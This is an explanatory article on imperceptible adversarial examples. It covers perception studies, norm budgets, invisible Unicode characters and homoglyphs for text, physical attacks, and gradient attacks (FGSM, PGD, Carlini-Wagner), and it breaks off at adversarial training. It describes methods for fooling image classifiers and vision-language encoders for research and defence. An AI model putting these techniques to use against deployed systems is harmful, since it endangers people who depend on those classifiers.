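# Imperceptible adversarial examples in vision and language models, and the role of training blind spots

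## What adversarial examples are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it as before. The usual illustration is an altered photograph. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a picture of a pig with noise added that is too faint to see; an image classifier labels the result an airliner. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records that researchers have since made such inputs for text, speech, video and malware detectors. Researchers still disagree about why models have this weakness. One early suggestion was that training leaves "blind spots", and assessing it requires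 settling what that phrase means and whether better training data would remove them.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input $x$ is a long list of pixel values, often scaled to between 0 and 1, and the labels might be the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. The function depends on the network's parameters $\theta$, which are its adjustable numbers. The loss, $\text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$, is a number measuring how badly the model does on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. It is usually close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

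Training lowers the loss with the help of a gradient, which is a list of slopes. For each number that one could change, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Training uses the slopes for the parameters: the training program holds the images fixed, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The same calculation also yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Here the parameters stay fixed and there is one slope per pixel, so anyone who has the gradient knows which pixels to brighten and which to darken, each by a very small amount, to make the loss climb fastest. Mądry and colleagues set the two problems next to each other:

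$$\text{training:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack:}\quad \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is the difference between the altered input and the original, and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use.

Training minimises the average loss over a finite set of examples, in the hope that the average will also be low on new inputs from the same source. Testing depends on the same hope, since the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images. Mądry and Kolter, in their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, call it a basic limitation that people use models on inputs that do not follow the training distribution. The gap is even wider when an attacker chooses the input. An image that almost never occurs has almost no weight in an average over typical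 images, so a model can fail on it completely and still score very well. Mądry and colleagues think adversarial examples should surprise nobody, because standard training does not require correct answers under the worst available perturbation. That seems right, but it does not explain why the errors lie so close to ordinary images.

### The formal definition

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, represent the correct answer by a labelling oracle, $\mathcal{O}$, which in practice means people looking at the picture. (The oracle may also reply that an input has no label, as with a scribble in a collection of digits.) Take an input that the model gets right, so that $f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x) = y$. Then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

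$$\delta \in \Delta, \qquad f(x + \delta) \neq y, \qquad \mathcal{O}(x + \delta) = y.$$

In words, the change is an allowed one, and it moves the model's answer without moving the correct answer.

A computer can check the first two conditions, but the third needs a person, which is impractical when a search tries many candidates. Researchers therefore usually choose $\Delta$ small enough that they can assume the third condition holds. For images, they most often set a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, which is the most that any one pixel value may change, although a single number cannot fully capture what people notice. Other kinds of input need other sets. For example, a spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning, and someone disguising a malicious PDF file can add content but cannot safely remove it.

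The third condition can fail. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and models hardened against small changes still labeled it a 3. With a large budget of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, their handmade alterations led people to switch their label in 88% of cases. A model that keeps its old answer for such an image is wrong. Whether the definition works therefore depends on the choice of $\Delta$, and a claim that a model is "robust within $\varepsilon$" is useful only where changes of that size leave the correct label unchanged.

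Definitions also differ on whether an adversarial example must be imperceptible. The NIST glossary requires only a modified test input that makes a deployed model misbehave, whereas *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, includes the word "imperceptible". Attackers outside the laboratory do not seem to care much whether their changes are visible. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of computing an optimal perturbation. Imperceptible examples are a narrower and stranger class, and researchers can learn more from them about how the models work.

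### What the attacker controls, wants and knows

Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, which means causing an error by altering the input to a trained model. In poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, inserting or changing training examples or tampering with the parameters so that the model learns something wrong. A backdoor attack combines the two, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input. The altered input may look much like an adversarial example, but it causes an error because someone taught the model to make it. Evasion is more puzzling because it works even though nobody taught the model the error.

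An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack, which is harder, succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) applies the same distinction to models that describe pictures. An untargeted attacker tries to spoil the description, while a targeted attacker tries to obtain a specific description of something the picture does not show. Older security papers may use these terms differently. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, and they call an error "specific" if the attacker picks the wrong label and "generic" otherwise.

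A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, which may be probabilities for every label or just the final label. Some attackers fall in between, such as those who know the network's design but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but researchers rely on it because it gives the most severe test of a model. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training data were pictures of animals.

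Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. It lets a black-box attacker, who cannot compute the target model's gradients, make adversarial examples on a surrogate model they can inspect and use them against the target.

### The 2013 discovery

Biggio and Roli trace the subject to 2004 and object to the many accounts that start it with deep networks. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to attack more complicated models. One of them, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and detectors of malicious PDF files, including small neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, cited here in a version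 dated 2017).

Biggio and colleagues observed that following the gradient can carry an altered input into regions with hardly any training data. Such blind spots do not necessarily help an attacker. Training does little to determine the model's output there, which makes the output unpredictable rather than reliably wrong, and the attacker may get stuck without evading the model. They therefore added a term that pulled the search towards regions dense with legitimate examples.

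The other group gave the phenomenon its name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Today this is called a targeted white-box attack. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate one that balanced the size of the change against the loss for label $l$.

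They tried it on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits; on AlexNet, which had made deep learning famous in 2012; and on a large network trained without labels on about 10 million images from YouTube. They reported that for every network and sample, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. In one figure, AlexNet labelled all the altered images "ostrich". The average distortion there was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

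The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise of standard deviation 1 to the digits, people could hardly read them, yet the network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested whether adversarial examples depend on the accidents of one training run or one set of images. The researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves. They trained two networks with different architectures on the first half and a third network on the second. They then altered test images to fool one of the first two networks and fed them to the other two networks. They ran the test with the smallest changes that worked and again with the changes magnified to a standard deviation of 0.1.

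| Change to the test images | Error of the other network from the same half | Error of the network from the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, magnified to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

These networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. The smaller changes therefore transferred only modestly to the network with different training data, and the 43% figure depends on the magnified changes. But random noise of the same strength did almost nothing, so the examples must depend on something the networks share. The experiment makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from the particular images a network was trained on. It cannot rule out broader gaps in coverage, because both halves of the training data came from one source and would lack the same kinds of image.

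Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots", with a structure connected to the data distribution "in a non-obvious way". They tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely packed that one lies near virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They said they did not know how common such inputs are. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote of blind spots "in our training algorithms", which places the fault in the training method rather than the finished network, and the phrase has had more than one meaning since.

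### How text and images reach a language model

A language model is also a kind of classifier. At each step it takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so it too has a loss and a gradient, but its input takes a different form.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are numbered pieces cut by a program called a tokenizer. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Their vocabulary is built by starting from single characters or bytes, then repeatedly finding the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text and adding the merged pair. The result is typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), with the most common words as single tokens (*Large Language Models*, 2026). To process new text, the tokenizer turns it into bytes, applies the merges in the order they were learned, and outputs the numbers of the resulting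 tokens (*Supernova*, 2025). For example, a vocabulary that contains "He" but no longer merge turns "Hello" into "He", "l", "l", "o" (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The model receives only the numbers, not the shapes of the letters, so two strings that look the same on a screen can reach it as different lists. An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255 of its range, but every change to text is a whole substitution, insertion or deletion. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the main difficulties in carrying adversarial examples over from images.

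Most current vision-language models, according to *LRCP* (2026), consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and the projector converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for its tokens. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the two steps as $\mathbf{X} = \mathcal{E}_v(\mathbf{I})$ and $\mathbf{Z} = \mathcal{P}(\mathbf{X})$, where $\mathbf{I}$ is the image. The language model then reads $\mathbf{Z}$ together with the user's text. In Google's open model Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging over blocks of that grid reduces it to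 16 by 16, so the language model gets 256 "visual tokens". Unlike text tokens, which come from a fixed list, visual tokens change continuously with the pixels, so the input gradient is available again. An attacker does not have to compute it through the whole system, since the attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* works on the image encoder alone.

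## What makes a change imperceptible

Researchers use a formula to measure how much an altered image differs from the original, because people can't inspect every candidate image in a search. The usual formulas are easy to compute but match human perception only roughly.

### Norms, and what 8/255 allows

Write the perturbation as a list of numbers $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$, one for each pixel value. The two most common measures of its size are

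$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which Szegedy and colleagues minimised in 2013. Some attacks instead use ℓ0, which counts the pixels that changed.

A digital photograph typically stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025) gives the common ℓ∞ budget as 8/255, which lets each number move up or down by at most 8, or about 3% of the full range. A mid-grey pixel at (128, 128, 128) could become slightly darker at (120, 120, 120), slightly lighter at (136, 136, 136), or faintly tinted at (136, 120, 128). Every pixel may change at once.

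An ℓ2 budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a length of about 12.2. With the same budget, the attacker could turn a 7 by 7 block of pixels from black to white and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

Researchers had practical reasons for choosing these norms. Goodfellow and colleagues used ℓ∞ in 2014 because digital devices round off very small differences in each value. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice "reasonable but arbitrary", since what people notice also depends on how many pixels change. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow adds that norms are convenient to program and to study mathematically. He also supports ℓ∞ over ℓ2 with an example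 from MNIST, where he found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in Euclidean distance. Noise that moves each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.3 has a length of 8.4, although the digit usually stays legible. The noisy 7 is therefore further from the original than the 9 is under ℓ2, but it is correctly ranked as closer under ℓ∞, where the distances are 0.3 for the noise and 0.996 for the 9.

Researchers use lp norms partly out of habit. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes these norms as the de facto standard, and Duhme, Eilers and Jiang observe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers typically pick one without systematically studying how it affects what people see.

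A budget of 8/255 lies near the edge of what people notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed online participants an original photograph and an altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. Participants answered "different" for 7% of pairs at a budget of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, so changes of 2/255 were almost invisible, but participants often noticed changes of 8/255. The alterations targeted classifiers that the researchers had hardened against that kind of attack, which may have made the changes easier to see than usual. Jabary cites a result even less favourable to imperceptibility, in which people detected images altered with a small ε with 85.4% accuracy.

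### Hard to see but far away

The ℓp distance between two images can be large when people see no difference and small when they do. Few viewers would notice if a whole photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, but each pixel would take its neighbour's value, which is a large change wherever a dark edge meets a light background. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small images that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated to fool a classifier. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and at least one had moved by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget large enough to admit those images would also admit almost any other picture.

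Defences have the same gap. Laidlaw and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier with ℓ∞ perturbations, which means they trained it on perturbed inputs made against it as it learned. The classifier labelled 55.7% of test photographs correctly under an ℓ∞ attack, but 4.6% under an attack that slightly warps the image. Participants noticed the warping in 17% of pairs and the ℓ∞ changes in 11%, so the difference in visibility was much smaller than the difference in accuracy.

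### Close by but plainly different

The opposite failure is a large visible change that measures as a small distance. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) attributes this to norms giving every pixel equal weight, whereas people rely heavily on some pixels, such as those that form edges. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19, and then added random noise of the same length to the original. The noise was imperceptible, but any ℓ2 budget that permits it also permits the pineapple.

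Sharif and colleagues measured how much room the usual thresholds leave for such changes. They asked 399 people to name what was shown in images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten categories. Some participants saw the originals, some saw adversarial images made only to fool a model, and others saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well.

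| Change allowed | Originals | Altered to fool a model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 to 5% of pixels on average (ℓ0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Thumbnails, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Thumbnails, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are participants' average accuracy, judged by the original label. Even the ordinary attack made people less accurate at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, which is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues conclude that the threshold alone does not guarantee that a change is imperceptible, but they do not conclude that other researchers' published examples were visible.

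This problem can affect even a certificate of robustness, which is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given input. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published a digit classifier with certificates for 87% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the digit itself within that budget. For each of 100 test images, their program found the most similar training image with a different label, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit to look more like it. They then asked 40 people which digits the altered images showed.

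The certified model's answers matched the original labels on 96% of these images, but matched the people's answers on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the team's 50 handmade images, agreement with people fell to 12%, about chance. A budget of 0.4 is very large for white digits on black, because a stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 while the background beside it rises from 0 to 0.4. At 0.5, any image could be turned into the same uniform grey. The certificate still correctly proves that the model gives the same answer for every image in a set, but people see more than one digit in that set.

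Training a model to resist small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that alter an image's label for people. When images were automatically altered within a budget of 0.3, people gave about a fifth of them a new label. An ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of those images, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 gave it for none.

### Distances modelled on human sight

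Image researchers were looking for better measures long before research on adversarial examples began. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images and gives identical images a score of 1. It too can give low scores to images that look alike and high scores to images that look different. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly shifted copy. Swapping the faces of two actors in a photograph gave a score of 0.95, higher than the 0.87 they got by adding some noise to the original.

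LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses a neural network as the measuring device. A program feeds both images to an image classifier and records the activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer. It rescales them and joins them into one long vector, $\phi(x)$. The distance between the images is then

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2.$$

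LPIPS is a Euclidean distance between a neural network's activations for two images instead of between their pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with their participants' answers for seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and found a correlation of 0.94 when the network was AlexNet. Even an untrained network with random parameters did better than the ℓ2 norm. They also used LPIPS to set the budget in adversarial training. The resulting classifier labeled 32.5% of photographs correctly under every one of five attacks, none of which they had used in training, compared with 12.3% after training with an ℓ2 budget and 0.5% with an ℓ∞ budget.

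*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which no pixel norm fitted human perception, and neither did SSIM or a distance computed from a deep network. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) also found that norms do not correlate with human judgement. They published a database of human ratings and used it to compare fifteen alternative measures.

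Part of the disagreement about deep-network distances may come from averaging. The correlation of 0.94 is between averages for whole attacks, and a measure can rank attacks well while misjudging many individual images. Laidlaw and colleagues gave two of their attacks the same maximum LPIPS distance of 0.5, yet participants noticed the changes in 9% of pairs for one and 27% for the other. LPIPS is probably the better guide available, but it is itself a neural network, and an attacker can search for changes whose visibility it underestimates.

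A perfect measure may be unattainable. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with human labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance for digits, someone could label every new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each digit and copying the label of the nearest. Building the distance is therefore as hard as solving the recognition task perfectly. This argument concerns changes of label, so it doesn't rule out an accurate measure of the narrower question of which changes people can see.

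### Three standards for text

Text cannot change in tiny steps as pixels can, but standards for an imperceptible change can still be stricter or looser. The strictest requires the altered text to look identical on the screen. Invisible characters, which are character codes that leave no mark, can meet this standard. So can homoglyphs, which look like other characters but have different codes, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a".

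A looser standard allows changes that only a careful reader would notice, such as two swapped letters in the middle of a long word. Jabary cites evidence that people can detect altered texts with at least 70% accuracy, so a change that passes a casual reading may still be detectable. The loosest standard allows any visible change that keeps the meaning, including synonyms and rewritten sentences. It guarantees only that the correct answer stays the same, so calling such changes "imperceptible" is not quite accurate.

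In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) looked for characters that meet the strictest standard, leaving no visible trace. They wanted to mark documents invisibly so that authors could later find out whether someone had trained a language model on them. Unicode, which assigns a code to every character, has 235 codes in its "Control" and "Format" categories. Li and colleagues displayed each one in a terminal window, a text document and a CSV file (a plain-text table), and discarded those that showed a symbol or disturbed the layout. This left 130 characters.

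They warn that invisibility depends on the context, because some of these characters produce symbols or gaps in certain browsers and text editors. In PDF files, only 20 of the 130 characters stayed invisible and could still be extracted with one font, and only 2 with another. Results varied less across tokenizers. Nine of the ten they tried registered all 130 characters, and the tenth registered all but six. A program can therefore check whether two texts look identical on screen by drawing both and comparing the pixels, but each check covers only one font and one piece of software.

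### Stickers, stripes and brief glimpses

The formal definition requires that the change leave the correct answer the same, but not that the change be hidden. Several well-known cases test whether this is the right definition.

Researchers have put stickers on stop signs to make a classifier misread them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the stickers are conspicuous. A driver would see them, take them for vandalism and stop anyway, so the altered sign is an adversarial example even though the change is obvious. Putting a bag over the sign would also defeat the classifier, and more easily, but people could not read the sign either, so the classifier's failure would not depart from human judgement.

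Striped patterns are a less clear case. Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with a pair of cameras, by matching each point in one image to the same point in the other and measuring the offset between them. A repeating pattern creates many equally plausible matches, and the system may choose a wrong one. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and a self-driving system then judged part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking.

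A person clearly sees the projected pattern and still knows roughly how far away the car is, so the projection fits the definition. An ordinary striped fence can cause the same mistake through the same mechanism, but this is a natural error and not an adversarial example because nobody designed the fence to mislead a camera. The team found the weakness in traditional depth algorithms as well as in AI models, which suggests that gaps in training data are not its only source. The researchers addressed it by changing the methods instead of adding more examples of patterns.

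When people see an image only briefly, it is also unclear whose judgement should count. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made images to fool ten classifiers at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, large enough to notice.

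People made more mistakes on these images than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, so the noise alone does not explain the effect. In another test, participants had to choose between two incorrect labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the label that the perturbation favoured more often than chance. Although these images can mislead people who see them briefly, people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. Any statement about what "a person" would see therefore needs to say how long the person looks.

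### Whether imperceptibility belongs in the definition

Gilmer and colleagues make the main case for leaving imperceptibility out of the definition of adversarial examples. They grouped attackers by what each must preserve and looked for a realistic example of each group.

| What the attacker must produce | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can distinguish from the original | None that they found compelling |
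| A change that keeps the content of a given input | A pirated boxing match, cropped to escape a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of the pirated match will put up with odd cropping because they want to see the fight. In many of the cases, a less visible change would help the attacker, but an attacker who could not manage one would use a more visible one. A defence that stops only invisible changes would not stop that attack. Elsayed and colleagues add a logical objection. If adversarial examples were imperceptible by definition, none could fool a human, because changing what a person takes an image to show changes what the person perceives, and it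 would be impossible to describe their experiment.

Sharif and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are dangerous because people do not recognise them. If an airport guard notices a disguise, the guard can stop the person wearing it. This is true, but it shows that a disguise must avoid suspicion, not that the change must be imperceptible. The guard has no photograph of the undisguised face to compare, so the disguise has to look like an ordinary face but need not resemble the original one. A large, visible change can meet that requirement.

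The scientific case for studying imperceptible changes seems stronger. Tramèr and colleagues note that the broadest definition of an adversarial example, which counts any deliberately induced error, has proved difficult to work with because it depends on people's labels. A change too small to see avoids that difficulty because nobody can argue that it made the picture ambiguous. Gilmer and colleagues criticize work that claims to improve security, but they accept that there may be good reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations. One such reason is to find out why models make these errors. That research needs imperceptible examples as a test case, with the viewer, viewing time and display stated, but it does not need a definition that requires imperceptibility.

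## How small changes to images are found and trained against

The simplest classifier that a small change can fool only multiplies and adds. It gives each pixel value $x_i$ a fixed weight $w_i$, computes the score $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose that an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The best plan is to brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full $\varepsilon$. Every pixel then adds $\varepsilon |w_i|$ to the score, so the total shift is

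$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If every weight is 0.01 in size and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, a change matched to the signs of the weights moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 47. Choosing each sign at random would typically move it by only about 0.12, because the increases and decreases would mostly cancel. The matched shift is 388 times as large, which is the square root of 150,528. In general, matched changes to $n$ values add up to $n$ times the effect of one, while random changes, like the steps of a random walk, typically add up to about $\sqrt{n}$ times, so the ratio between them is about $\sqrt{n}$. Random noise can therefore be harmless at a strength where a matched change is ruinous, as Szegedy and colleagues had seen in 2013.

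Goodfellow and colleagues based an explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. The limit on how much each pixel can change stays the same as images get larger, but the combined effect of changing every pixel by that amount keeps growing. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of test digits wrong. When they changed every pixel's value by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight, it got 99% wrong.

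A shift changes the classifier's answer only if it is larger than the original score. Suppose that the pixels of a cat photograph agree with the weights by 0.2 each on average. The score is then about 301, so a shift of 47 doesn't change the answer. The attack succeeds when the average evidence per pixel is weaker than $\varepsilon$, which happens when a classifier relies on many faint cues. These cues can add up to a confident answer because a large image has many pixels, and small changes to those pixels add up for the same reason.

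### Three attacks that use the gradient

A deep network is not linear, but the gradient gives a linear approximation to it near any one image. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. This is the same kind of sum as before, with $g$ in place of the weights, so the best change under the approximation follows the signs of $g$:

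$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient. On MNIST, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 made a maxout network (a neural network built from linear pieces) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

FGSM maximises a linear approximation of the loss, so it can fail when that approximation is poor. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes a single full-size step. If the gradient changes along the way, the step can overshoot a nearby image that the model would misclassify, or end at one it still classifies correctly.

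Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many short steps and measuring the slope again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of a step and $\Pi$ is a projection, which returns the image to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this just means cutting back any pixel that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. (It climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that comes from the usual name of the algorithm.)

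PGD tries to maximise the true loss within the budget, but like any hill-climbing method it can stop at a local maximum well below the highest one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better. The runs support this but don't prove it, since all of them could have missed a rare, much higher maximum. PGD also fails when the gradient is uninformative, as it is under some defences.

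Carlini and Wagner changed the goal. Instead of fixing a budget and looking for the worst error inside it, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the same problem in 2013, but the new attack solved it much better. Its main version minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ 0\Big).$$

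$Z(x')_i$ is the raw score, or logit, that the network gives label $i$ before it converts the scores to probabilities. The function $f$ measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is at least as high. After that, only the size of the change matters. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the image hardly changes, and if it is too large, the image reaches the target label but changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find the smallest $c$ that worked.

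Using logits was important because a very confident network's probabilities barely change when the image changes slightly. For the usual loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half near the adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. This attack can also get stuck at a change that is only locally the smallest, so they restarted it from several points to reduce the risk. It was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

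They compared the methods on targeted attacks with randomly chosen target labels. The third dataset, ImageNet, is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each cell gives the attack success rate and, in brackets, the largest pixel change on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the successful attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
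| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

The single-step attack did badly even though the researchers tried it at many strengths. Reaching one particular label out of a thousand takes more precision than reaching any wrong label, and measuring the slope once isn't precise enough. Most of the improvement came from repeating the step. The slower attack found somewhat smaller changes still, and on the ImageNet network it could produce any desired label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

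An attacker who sees only the model's outputs must use trial and error instead of the gradient. If the model reports its confidence, a simple search can work. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes one that repeatedly picks a random direction from a fixed set and uses the confidence scores to tell whether a step in that direction helps. The exact direction does not matter much when the image is close to the boundary between two labels. *Square Attack* (2019) also uses random search, and reports more successes with fewer queries than earlier black-box methods. If the model returns only a label, the attacker learns much less, because most small steps leave the label unchanged. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) divides the methods for this case into random searches around the boundary and methods that estimate a gradient, for example from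 neighbouring points. Researchers judge these attacks mainly by how many queries they need, because each query may take time and money.

### Training against the worst case

To get a model that resists attack, one can replace the loss on each training image with the largest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause there, and minimise the average of that instead:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

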